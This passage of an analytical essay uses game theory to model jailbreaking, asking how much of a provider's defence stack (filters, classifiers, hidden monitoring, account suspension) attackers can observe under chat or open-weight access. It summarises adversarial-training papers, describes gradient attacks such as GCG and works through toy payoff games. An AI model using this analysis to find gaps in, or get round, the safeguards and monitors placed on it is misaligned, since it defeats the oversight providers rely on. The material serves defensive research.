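# What jailbreak attackers can observe of a model's defences under different forms of access

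## What the defender commits to and what it means to observe it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its provider has tried to prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon. Providers use several defences at once, and nearly all of them are in place before any given attacker starts. Jailbreaking therefore resembles a Stackelberg game, a concept from economics in which one player commits to a strategy and a second player sees it and responds. Several research groups have recently modelled jailbreaking this way. The comparison holds only to the extent that the attacker can see the provider's defences, which depends on how the provider lets outsiders use the model. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can study them for as long as they like, while someone using a chat window sees little beyond the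 model's replies.

### The defence stack

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, divide the layers of defence against jailbreaks into those that act during training and those that act while the model is answering. In training, developers reward the model for replies that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or that fit a written list of principles (Constitutional AI). The rewarded replies include refusals of harmful requests. While the model is answering, a perplexity filter can reject prompts that contain very improbable strings of text, which some automated attacks produce. Another method, SmoothLLM, makes small random changes to copies of the prompt, on the theory that these changes will break a fragile attack.

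A company that runs a chat service usually adds more. It writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. It runs classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs. It chooses sampling settings, which control how random each reply is, and it suspends the accounts of users who misbehave. It also has some rule, written or not, for when to change any of this. Together with the model's weights, these make up the defence stack. The configuration is the version of the stack in force at a given moment.

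Calling the stack a commitment means that the provider fixes it before the attacker acts and does not change it in response to that attack. The stack can still include defences that react. If a provider decides in advance that five flagged messages lead to a suspension, the suspension is a reaction, but the provider has already committed to the rule that triggers it.

### Moving first

In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) describes the standard example of a Stackelberg game, in which two firms compete on quantity. One firm, the leader, commits to an output before its rival, the follower, decides. The leader may do much better this way than if both decided at once. Conitzer states that the leader must be unable to go back on the commitment and that the follower must see it before moving.

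His smallest example has four cells. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does, since she gets 1 rather than 0 against Left and 3 rather than 2 against Right. The column player can work this out, so he plays Left, and each of them gets 1. If the row player instead commits to Down and the column player sees this before choosing, he plays Right, which gives him 1, because Left would give him 0. The row player then gets 2 instead of 1, even though Down is the worse move for her when both choose at once.

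She gains only if he sees her commitment. If she committed to Down in secret, he would still expect Up and play Left, and she would get 0. Announcing Down without committing to it would not help either, as Conitzer notes, because she would still do better by switching to Up, and he knows that.

Some vocabulary is needed from here on. A pure strategy is one definite choice. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A best response is whatever pays a player most, given the other's strategy. In the notation of *Pure or Unstable* (2026), a paper on Stackelberg commitments, the leader has pure strategies $S_L$ and the follower $S_F$, and the follower's payoff is $u_F$. Against a leader who plays the mixed strategy $\sigma_L$, the follower's best pure responses are those that maximise the expected payoff:

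$$\arg\max_{s_F \in S_F} \sum_{s_L \in S_L} \sigma_L(s_L)\, u_F(s_L, s_F)$$

The leader anticipates this and commits to the $\sigma_L$ that leaves her best off after the follower responds. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the usual convention (the "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium) is that the follower chooses the one that is best for the leader.

### An early move that nobody sees

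Game theory models the order of moves by what each player can tell apart when they choose, rather than by the calendar. An information set is a group of points in the game that look the same to the player whose turn it is. Suppose a provider installs either filter A or filter B in March, and an attacker who first tries to get past it in June cannot tell which one it is. Both possibilities lie in one information set, even though the provider acted months earlier, so the attacker has to choose a single plan to use against either filter.

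So the attacker has the same plans available as if both sides chose at the same instant. The payoffs are also the same, so the equilibria are too, and the three months make no difference to the analysis. A game is simultaneous, in the technical sense, whenever neither side observes the other's choice before making its own.

Most work on security assumes that the attacker observes the defender's strategy. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets, and an attacker studies the defender's strategy before picking a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using them for AI safety, for example to decide which training data to audit. They concede that nobody will see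 an auditing strategy in full, but defend the assumption as "a conservative design principle" because a policy that works despite partial leaks will probably work under milder conditions.

Whether it is conservative to assume that the attacker sees everything depends on the payoffs. If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, seeing more never hurts the attacker, so this assumption is the worst case for the defender. In Conitzer's four-cell game, the leader does better when the follower is watching, so assuming that the follower watches is optimistic. Both cases can arise for a provider. It loses if attackers learn where a classifier is weak, but gains if they learn that the provider does suspend accounts.

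### Three orders of moves

In papers on jailbreaks, "going first" can have at least three meanings. In deployment, a provider fixes its defence stack and releases the model, and attackers then search for a weakness. In conversation, a prompt comes before a reply. In training, developers train an attacking model against a defending one and update the two either in turn or together.

The defender moves first in deployment by choosing a policy. A policy is a rule that assigns a reply, or a probability distribution over replies, to every prompt anyone could send. The provider fixes it months ahead. In conversation the defender moves second, because it replies to the attacker's prompt, but that reply comes from the policy already chosen, and nobody at the company makes a new decision.

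Training order is fixed by the time of release. It affects the provider's final weights, but not how much of them an outsider can see.

### Why the published games differ

Four recent papers model jailbreaking as a game, each with a different set-up. Much of the disagreement comes from which of these orders each paper assumes.

Han and Zhu's introduction describes the defender as a leader who commits to a safety policy before the attacker acts, as in deployment. In their formal game, the defender instead commits to a single reply in each round, and the attacker sees that reply before writing the next prompt. If the game ends in a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise, both get 0. The attacker writes an opening prompt before the first round, so the turns alternate as in any chat, and the defender leads only because Han and Zhu start each round at the reply.

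Han and Zhu's game has perfect information, so both sides see the whole history of prompts and replies. In equilibrium the attacker picks each follow-up by looking ahead to the end of the conversation, which also requires knowing how the defender would answer prompts that nobody has sent yet. The attacker in their experiments lacks this knowledge. It is a search program that treats the target as a black box and finds out what works by sending prompts, up to 200 in a run. Against the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, the stronger version of the search found 79 jailbreaks on average in 200 rounds, and about 39 with their proposed defence switched on. Those figures measure an attacker that is still learning the game tree, which the equilibrium attacker already knows.

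In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) model a round in which the attacker chooses a prompt, and the defender sees it and replies. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's reply is optimal for every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send. The attacker is the Stackelberg leader here. It anticipates the defender's entire reply policy and picks the prompt that does best against it. Wen and colleagues prove that if the defender always has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, it never gives an unsafe reply to any prompt at equilibrium.

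To approximate this, they train two separate models in turns, freezing one while updating the other. During its turn, the attacking model can sample the frozen defender's replies and learn from their scores, but its updates don't use the defender's weights. The results fall well short of the theorem. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, training cut the success rate of one fixed set of adversarial prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%. Against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation, with ten attack strategies allowed per harmful request, the rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

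*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a zero-sum game, in which each side's gain is the other's loss. In its system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender, and both roles contribute to the same update. The attacker moves first in each round. Each role reasons in private before it speaks, and the opponent sees only the final text. The solution concept is Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither side could gain by changing only its own. This definition requires the attacker's policy to be a best response to the defender's, but it does not require the attacker to observe the defender's policy.

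Their safety theorem has a short proof. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and refusing is always safe. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0, so the supposed equilibrium defender would gain by switching to blanket refusal, and then it was not in equilibrium to begin with. Liu and colleagues are careful to add that this describes an equilibrium and does not promise that training will reach one. (Wen and colleagues object that it guarantees safety only in expectation, where their own result covers every reply the defender might give.)

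The argument rules out every prompt, regardless of who chooses it or what they know. An attacker who had read the whole equilibrium policy would do no better than one who had not. The general reason, given by Conitzer, is that in a two-player zero-sum game the best mixed strategies to commit to in public are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies. The dispute over who leads therefore matters less than it first appears for the safety part of the payoff, at least at equilibrium.

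*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) denies that the game is zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer, and the defender learns little about jailbreaks. The paper's system, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. The attacker and defender are separate models, and every training step updates both.

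In the mathematics of AdvGame, the defender's best policy does not depend on the attacker, because each prompt has a best reply whoever sent it. The attacker optimises against those best replies, so it has to know what they would be (in practice it samples replies from the current defender). The ideal defender in the derivation sees the original request and a label for harmful or harmless, but the trained defender sees only the attacker's rewording and has to infer the rest, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge. The best reply to an ambiguous prompt then depends on who tends to send such prompts, and therefore on the attacker's policy.

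Training order affects the finished model. When Paulus and colleagues stopped their attacker from improving, the defender failed on 16.6% of the adversarial prompts in one test set, compared with 8.5% when both models kept learning. Liu and colleagues froze the defender instead, and their attacker then used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. These findings are useful for building a defence, but a jailbreaker cannot tell from the chat window which procedure produced the finished model.

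None of the four games varies what the attacker knows about the defence. In each equilibrium, the attacker responds as though it knew how the defender would answer any prompt, but the programs that play the attacker learn what they can from the defender's replies. Some tests on finished defenders give the attacker more access. Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues both run GCG, an automated attack that needs access to the model's internals, alongside attacks that use only the model's replies.

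### Eight filters

The theorems of Wen et al. and Liu et al. concern a defender with no unsafe replies left to find, so knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker. Real defences have gaps, so the attacker's knowledge matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* suggests why these gaps exist. It models an attacker who disguises intent by combining devices such as role play and metaphor, and there are often far more combinations than a defender can realistically monitor.

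In the simplest case, a provider has eight filters and an attacker has eight families of attack. Each filter stops seven families, and no two filters leave the same family open. The provider picks a filter uniformly at random and installs it. The attacker then chooses a family for a single attempt.

| What the attacker knows | Best choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any family | 1 in 8 |
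| The probabilities, 1/8 for each filter | Any family | 1 in 8 |
| The filter in force | The family it leaves open | Certain |

Knowing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker here, because they are equal. Write $p_i$ for the probability of filter $i$. An attack from the family that filter $i$ leaves open succeeds with probability $p_i$, so an attacker who knows the probabilities chooses the family with the largest and succeeds with probability $\max_i p_i$. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/8, and it is exactly 1/8 when the provider chooses uniformly. A provider that favoured one filter would do worse against this attacker. If it used one filter 30% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, an attacker who knew this would succeed 30% of the time, while one who picked a family at random would still succeed 1/8 of the time.

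If the choice is uniform, then, the provider can publish its probabilities without weakening its defence, but publishing the outcome of the draw lets the attacker win whichever filter is drawn. The provider uses the same randomness on the same date in both cases, and only the attacker's information differs. An attacker who knows only the probabilities has all eight filters in one information set and must choose a single family to use against all of them. An attacker who sees the filter has eight information sets, each containing one filter, and has a winning answer for each.

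Conitzer illustrates this with his two-by-two game, where the leader can do better by committing to a mixture than by committing to Down. If she plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, and the follower sees those odds but not the result, he still does slightly better with Right, and she averages 2.49. Moving the odds closer to even brings her average as close to 2.5 as she likes. If he sees the result before he moves, he answers Up with Left and Down with Right, and her average drops to 1.51, less than the 2 she would get by always playing Down. The leader therefore has no reason to randomise when the follower can see the result before moving.

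"The attacker observes the defender's strategy" can therefore mean that the attacker knows the mixed strategy or that the attacker sees which configuration was drawn from it. In the eight-filter game, an attacker who knows only the mixed strategy has a 1 in 8 chance of guessing which filter is running, while one who sees the draw knows for certain. A provider that says it rotates its classifiers at random, but does not say which one is running, has disclosed a mixed strategy. If each classifier also has its own recognisable refusal message, the provider has disclosed the configuration as well, probably without meaning to. Most Stackelberg security games assume that the attacker knows the mixed strategy and sees nothing of the draw. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) points out this assumption and then relaxes it by letting part of the draw leak. *Stackelberg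 vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) relaxes the other part of the assumption, with an attacker who may not observe even the probabilities.

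## Games between full observation and none

Most attackers fall between a follower who sees the leader's whole strategy and one who sees none of it. Game theorists have modelled these intermediate cases in several ways. In some models, chance determines whether the follower sees the whole strategy or none of it. In others, he sees only some of its features, or sees all of it with occasional errors. A leader can keep most of her advantage in one model and lose all of it in another.

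### Observation by chance

The last part of *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* models a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can observe her strategy. Chance first decides this, with probability $p_{\text{obs}}$ that he can. She commits to a probability distribution over her options without learning the result, and then the attacker moves. If he can observe, he sees the distribution but not the option drawn from it, so he has a separate information set for each distribution she might have chosen. If he can't, all the distributions lie in one information set.

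The game is the Stackelberg game when $p_{\text{obs}} = 1$ and the simultaneous game when $p_{\text{obs}} = 0$. In between, the equilibrium may match neither. However, if one strategy is both the defender's best public commitment and her part of some Nash equilibrium, then for every value of $p_{\text{obs}}$ there is an equilibrium in which she plays it. In the proof, an attacker who observes her strategy gives his Stackelberg response, and one who doesn't plays his part of the Nash equilibrium. The defender can't gain against the first attacker by switching, because she is already making the best public commitment, or against the second, because she is already playing a best response to him. She therefore has no reason to switch, whatever the value of $p_{\text{obs}}$.

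The provider with eight filters doesn't need to find out whether attackers know the probabilities, because choosing uniformly among the filters is best either way.

The four-cell game with Up and Down, which the same paper uses, is less convenient. As before, an even mixture pays the leader 2.5 if the follower sees the odds and breaks ties in her favour, and Up pays her 1 if he sees nothing. What she should do in between takes only a little arithmetic. Down pays her 1 less than Up in either column, so playing it half the time costs her 1/2 on average. In return, a follower who is watching switches from Left to Right, which is worth 2 to her. A follower who isn't watching can't react to what she does. Her net gain from playing Down half the time is therefore

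$$2p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is positive once $p_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds 1/4. Below that, she plays Up and gets 1, as if nobody could ever see her. Above it, she mixes evenly, and a follower who sees nothing can work out that she does. He is then indifferent between his two columns. If he also breaks ties in her favour, she gets the full 2.5, even when 70% of followers are blind. If he breaks them against her, she gets $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2p_{\text{obs}}$, or 1.5 when half of them can see.

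The blind follower can rely on the leader here because he knows that others may be watching her. A jailbreaker at a chat window might reason the same way about a safeguard that outside testers have examined, though this reasoning is demanding. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* notes that an attacker who observes the defender's mixed strategy doesn't need to know her payoffs, while one who doesn't observe it must work it out from what she wants.

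A Stackelberg strategy is the defender's best choice if the attacker can observe it, and a Nash strategy applies if the attacker can't. In a security game with a single attack, any Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy whenever a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it. To test other cases, the paper generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack, the Stackelberg strategy differed from every Nash strategy in under 6% of games, even where that condition didn't hold. With two or three simultaneous attacks, this happened much more often.

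One of the paper's examples has three targets, one guard and an attacker who hits two targets. Each cell lists the payoff when the target has a guard, followed by the payoff when it doesn't.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | −11, −12 | 0, −3 | 0, −7 |
| Attacker | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 2 |

If the attacker can't observe the defender's strategy, he always attacks target 1, but she never guards it because a guard there would reduce her loss by only 1. She guards target 2 three-quarters of the time and target 3 the rest, and loses 14.1 on average. If he can observe her strategy, she guards targets 1 and 3 half the time each. He then attacks targets 2 and 3, and she loses only 6.5. Guarding target 1 does little to limit the damage from an attack there, but it is very useful for diverting the attacker to other targets, which works only if he knows about the guard.

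### Configurations that look alike

More often, an outsider can see some parts of a defence and not others. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, models this by grouping together the leader's pure strategies that the follower cannot tell apart. The follower can learn over time how often the leader plays from each set, but never how she chooses within a set, so she can build a reputation only for those frequencies.

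Write $\sigma_L(S)$ for the total probability that the leader's mixed strategy puts on set $S$. Another mixed strategy $\sigma_L'$ is indistinguishable from it if $\sigma_L'(S) = \sigma_L(S)$ for every set. A pair of strategies $(\sigma_L, \sigma_F)$ has no undetectable beneficial deviation if the follower is playing a best response and

$$u_L(\sigma_L', \sigma_F) \le u_L(\sigma_L, \sigma_F) \quad \text{for every } \sigma_L' \text{ indistinguishable from } \sigma_L.$$

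Within each set, the leader plays only what is best for her. She may pass up a better strategy in a different set, because the follower would eventually notice if she switched to it. Conitzer's solution is the pair meeting this test that gives the leader the highest utility. This is her preferred Nash equilibrium if the follower can't tell any of her strategies apart, and the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower can distinguish them all.

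Conitzer's first example has four rows and two columns, which he leaves abstract. The rows can represent a provider's choices about whether to require identity checks, which outsiders notice, and whether to monitor conversations, which they don't. The columns can represent the attacker's choice to go elsewhere or attack. The provider's payoff is listed first.

| | Identity checks | Hidden monitoring | Go elsewhere | Attack |
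|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | No | No | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | No | Yes | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | Yes | No | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | Yes | Yes | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the attacker observes nothing, the provider plays a, which gives it a higher payoff than b whether or not he attacks. The attacker knows this and attacks, so the provider gets 2. If the attacker can observe how often the provider plays a and b, the provider can commit to playing each half the time. He is then indifferent between attacking and going elsewhere. By the usual convention, ties are broken in the provider's favour, so he goes elsewhere and the provider averages 6.5.

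Suppose the attacker can observe only how often the provider requires identity checks. Rows a and b look the same to him, and so do c and d. Without identity checks, monitoring always lowers the provider's payoff, so he won't believe it plays b. With identity checks, monitoring lowers the provider's payoff by 1 if he goes elsewhere but raises it by 1 if he attacks. The provider therefore has its own reason to monitor as long as he attacks at least half the time.

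The best the provider can do is to play a half the time and d half the time, while the attacker attacks half the time. The attacker's expected payoff is then 1/2 whether or not he attacks, so he has no reason to change. The provider averages 4.5 when it plays a and 2.5 when it plays d, or 3.5 overall. If the provider played d less often, the attacker would always attack, and if he attacked less often, the provider would stop monitoring.

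An access regime, meaning everything an outsider may do with a model and see in return, groups a provider's configurations in the same way, by which ones the outsider can tell apart. Someone who has downloaded the weights can distinguish two versions of them but learns nothing about how the company suspends accounts. Someone using a chat window may learn about suspensions by being suspended, but can't distinguish between many different sets of weights. A safeguard deters attackers only if they can detect it or work out that the provider would want it even if it deterred no one. Monitoring meets this condition in row d but not in row b.

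Very small savings can destroy a hidden deterrent. The smallest version of another of Conitzer's constructions applies to a provider that runs one of two classifiers, each stopping one kind of attack.

| | Attack of kind 1 | Attack of kind 2 | Go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.05, 0 | 0.05, 0.75 | 0.95, 0.5 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.10, 0.75 | 0.10, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

If attackers know that the provider runs each classifier half the time, they expect 0.375 from either attack. They can get 0.5 by going elsewhere, so they do, and the provider averages 0.975. But the provider always gets 0.05 more from running classifier 2 than classifier 1. If attackers can't tell the classifiers apart, they expect the provider to run classifier 2 all the time. They then use the first kind of attack, and the provider gets 0.1. This is 0.875 less than it would get if attackers could check that it runs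 each classifier half the time.

Conitzer proves that this can happen with any number of strategies. In some games, the leader gets nearly the maximum when the follower can tell all the strategies apart, but nearly nothing if any two look alike. In others, the leader gets nothing when all the strategies look alike, but nearly the maximum once they are split into two distinguishable sets, whatever the split. In his simulations of games with random payoffs, moving from one set to two gave the leader most of the value of full commitment, which suggests that even a crude public signal can provide much of that value. Providers don't face random payoffs, though, so the simulation result may not apply to them.

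A provider can't solve this problem just by announcing that it has hidden monitoring, because the announcement doesn't change its incentives. Conitzer shows that when the leader knows what message the follower receives, sending messages can't raise the leader's payoff. If an outside inspector could confirm that the monitoring was running, attackers could tell a monitored model from an unmonitored one, which would split their information set in two.

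### Observation with errors

A follower may also get a signal about everything the leader does, but one that is sometimes wrong. The best-known result on this is from Bagwell (1995), who found in *Commitment and observability in games* that the first mover's advantage disappears with "even a slight amount of noise" in what the second mover sees.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. Each player chooses between S, the Stackelberg action, and C, the action they would choose if both moved at the same time.

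| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so when they choose at the same time, both play C and she gets 4. If the follower can see her choice perfectly, she plays S, he matches it and she gets 5.

If he gets the right signal 99% of the time, there is no longer an equilibrium in which she always plays S. In such an equilibrium he would be certain that she had played S, so he would dismiss a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But if he ignores the signal, she can switch to C and collect 6. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both play C, as they would if he had no signal. The same argument works at 99.99%.

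van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on considering only pure strategies. The game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a wrong signal. The leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The follower plays S whenever he gets the signal for S, and when he gets the signal for C he still plays S with probability

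$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

With 1% noise, a signal of C can arise because the leader played S and the signal was wrong, or because she played C and it was right. Both cases have probability 0.99 × 0.01, so the follower considers them equally likely. S and C then give him the same expected payoff, so he is willing to mix. He plays S about 49% of the time after that signal, which makes the leader indifferent between S and C. Her average payoff is 4.99 with 1% noise, about 4.88 with 10%, and 4.5 with 25%. Above 25% noise this equilibrium no longer exists, which agrees with Turocy's calculation that the signal must be right at least three-quarters of the time.

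So the leader's advantage can decline gradually or vanish at once, and the theory allows both. Van Damme and Hurkens argue that rational players would settle on the mixed equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of the reassurance to games with more players. They show that for almost all payoffs, a little noise leaves at least one of the noiseless game's subgame-perfect outcomes nearly intact. (A small cost of observing can also remove the value of commitment, according to *The Fragility of Commitment*.)

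Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a similar game with cash payoffs. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip to decide whether the experimenters would write the right or wrong signal on the outside. Each leader played against a different follower in every round.

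| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Only beginners facing 10% noise behaved at all as Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts, under which the last column would be close to zero in every row with noise. Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the action. In the games with noise, they answered a signal of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. Leaders in the games without noise did slightly worse than expected, and Huck and Müller suspect that this was because they were bored.

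Too few followers received a signal of C to show whether people mix as van Damme and Hurkens describe. Still, the experiment makes it seem unlikely that the leader would lose the whole advantage in practice. It also points to a weakness in applying Bagwell's argument to jailbreaking. Bagwell's follower ignores the evidence because he is already certain of what the leader did, but a jailbreaker whose prompt is refused lacks that certainty and will probably treat the refusal as evidence.

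### When partial observation is worse than none

In Conitzer's model, letting the follower tell more strategies apart never hurts the leader. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) studies a game in which the leader publicly commits to a group of actions, then picks one of them at the same moment as the follower moves. But in this game, some groupings can leave the leader with less than she would get if both players moved simultaneously without any prior commitment.

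The example is again two firms choosing how much to produce. If the leader produces $x$ and the follower produces $y$, the leader's profit is $x - xy - 0.6x^2$, and the follower's has the same form. When both choose at once, each produces 5/11 and the leader earns about 0.124. If the leader could commit to an exact quantity, it would produce 1, the follower would produce nothing, and the leader would earn 0.4.

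Suppose instead that she can promise only to produce within a middle range, from just above 1/8 up to 1/3, or to produce something outside that range. The second promise still allows 5/11, but it is risky because the follower may take it to mean that she will produce 1/8, and respond by producing about 0.73. Her best response to that would be about 0.23, which she has ruled out. The best quantity left to her is 1/8, so his belief is correct and she earns about 0.024. To avoid this, she promises the middle range, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081, roughly two-thirds of what she would earn with no commitment.

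Bizzotto and his co-authors show that the same outcomes can arise when the leader makes no promise and the follower observes only which group the leader's action belongs to. The leader can get less than her lowest payoff from simultaneous play when a group contains both very low and very high quantities. If the groups are non-overlapping intervals, she always gets at least that payoff.

She is also safe if the players always settle on the continuation that is best for her. Conitzer's solution assumes they do, and that assumption separates his result from this one. A provider faces the unfavourable grouping if attackers can't tell its laxest settings from its strictest but can recognise the moderate ones. Attackers may then assume the worst of the provider, which has no obvious way to make them assume the best.

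### Deterrence and secrecy

The eight-filter provider can only lose when attackers learn more, while most of the leaders above gain from it. The two cases differ in whether the attacker has a response that both sides prefer to a failed attack.

In one example game, a provider decides whether to run a safeguard. A successful jailbreak raises the attacker's payoff by 10 and lowers the provider's by 20. Each attempt lowers the attacker's payoff by 4 through time spent and accounts lost. The safeguard cuts the success rate from 100% to 20%, and running it lowers the provider's payoff by 3.

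| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on | −7, −2 | −3, 0 |
| Safeguard off | −20, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the attacker observes nothing, the provider can't rely on the safeguard to keep him away, because he knows that if he stayed away, the provider would save money by turning it off. In equilibrium the provider runs the safeguard three-quarters of the time, he attacks with probability 3/16, and the provider loses 3.75 on average. If he knows how often the safeguard runs but not whether it is on, the provider can commit to running it three-quarters of the time. He is then indifferent between attacking and staying away, and he stays away, so the provider loses only 2.25 on average. If he can see whether the safeguard is on before he decides, the provider should always leave it on. It then loses 3, which is more than when he knows only the odds but still less than when he observes nothing.

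This works because each attempt costs the attacker something. If attempts were free, he would expect to gain 2 even with the safeguard on, so he would always attack. The provider would then always run the safeguard and lose 7, whatever the attacker could observe. With these numbers, the safeguard can deter him only if an attempt costs him more than 2. The provider gains nothing from this cost, which is one reason security games are usually not zero-sum.

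When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, deterrence plays no role, and the harm to the defender depends on what the attacker learns. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) gives a small example of a computer network with two short routes to a target and one long one. An intruder succeeds 80% of the time on an unprotected short route and 35% of the time on the long one. The defender can protect only one point. If the intruder sees which one, he takes an unprotected short route and succeeds 80% of the time. If he sees nothing and thinks every point is equally likely to be protected, he picks one short route and stays on it, and his success rate averages 60% over the four points the defender might protect.

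Kouam and Rass call the first case the Stackelberg game, but they allow the defender only pure strategies because, they say, network administrators need clear decisions. Their intruder therefore sees the actual configuration. A defender who protected each short route half the time and published those odds would limit the intruder to a 40% chance of success, since either short route would be blocked half the time and the long one offers only 35%. In this example, as with the eight filters, the harm comes from showing the configuration.

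Some defences work best when attackers know how likely each filter is to be used but not which one is running. Suppose that a jailbreak is again worth 10 and an attempt costs 4, and that the provider uses its eight filters with equal probability. An attacker who knows only these odds expects to gain 10/8, or 1.25, from an attempt, which is less than the attempt costs, so he stays away. An attacker who can also see which filter is running will attack and succeed every time.

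Changing one payoff can sometimes reverse the answer. Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, describe a police station that has either one or two patrols each day, with equal probability, and three districts to protect. If an unguarded district is attacked, the police lose 12 in two of the districts and 2 in the third, and the attacker gains the same amount. If the attacked district is guarded, both sides get 0.

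On a strong day, when the police have two patrols, they lose 1.5 on average if they reveal both and commit publicly to how they will use them. If they disguise one patrol, the attacker can't tell a strong day from a weak one. He underestimates the protection of the two valuable districts, attacks one of them and always fails, so the police lose nothing. On weak days they lose 6 either way, so secrecy is better in this example.

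Guo and colleagues then raise the police's gain from catching an attacker in the third district to 8, so the game is no longer zero-sum. When the attacker can see both patrols, he goes to that district, where a patrol is waiting a quarter of the time. The police now gain 0.5 on average, compared with 0 if they disguise a patrol, so they do better when both patrols are visible. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy helps the defender when a game is close to zero-sum, and that public commitment can help more as the game moves further from zero-sum.

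A provider therefore has to know something about its attackers, and the same safeguard may face two kinds. Some risk losing a paid account or being prosecuted, and could easily turn to another model, so they are worth deterring. Others make free, anonymous attempts and want to break this particular model. They have little to lose, and what they learn about the defence mostly helps them find a gap in it.

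Exposing defences can backfire if the defender misjudges what the attacker values. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, study a government that exposes its defences to influence which target a terrorist chooses, without knowing exactly how much he values each one. If he values the targets much more than the government believes, it may waste money by over-protecting the most valuable ones. If he values them much less, it may suffer more damage because it left the less valuable ones undefended.

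## Open weights and testing against a fully informed attacker

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights as files that anyone with enough computing power can run, copy and change. An attacker can therefore work on their own computer, where they have no account to lose and the developer can't see them trying. Downloading the weights comes closer to the sequential game than any other way outsiders use models.

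### What a downloader has

Security researchers call this white-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines it as complete knowledge of the model. The attacker has the architecture and all the parameters, can observe internal states and can compute gradients. The internal states, or activations, are the numbers a model computes on the way from a prompt to a reply. A gradient measures how a score changes as its inputs change, so an attacker can use one to estimate which edits to a prompt would make a forbidden reply more likely. A chat user can only look for such edits by trial and error.

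According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from a company that publishes its own models, researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. They found, for instance, that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply.

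Attackers who download the weights can also make as many private attempts as their hardware allows. Nasr and colleagues report that the automated attack GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one string of 20 tokens. A chat service would almost certainly notice that many queries from one customer, but nobody else sees them when the attacker runs the model on their own machine.

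In the eight-filter game, someone who downloads the model is the attacker who knows which filter is in force. Choosing the filter at random wouldn't help the developer much, because the draw would happen on the downloader's machine, where he could fix the result or repeat the draw until he got a filter that suited him.

Even so, an attacker who knows everything about a model may not know how to beat it. The follower in a textbook game works out his best response effortlessly, but a downloader still has to search an enormous number of possible prompts, even though he has all the information he needs. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

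### A commitment that nobody can withdraw

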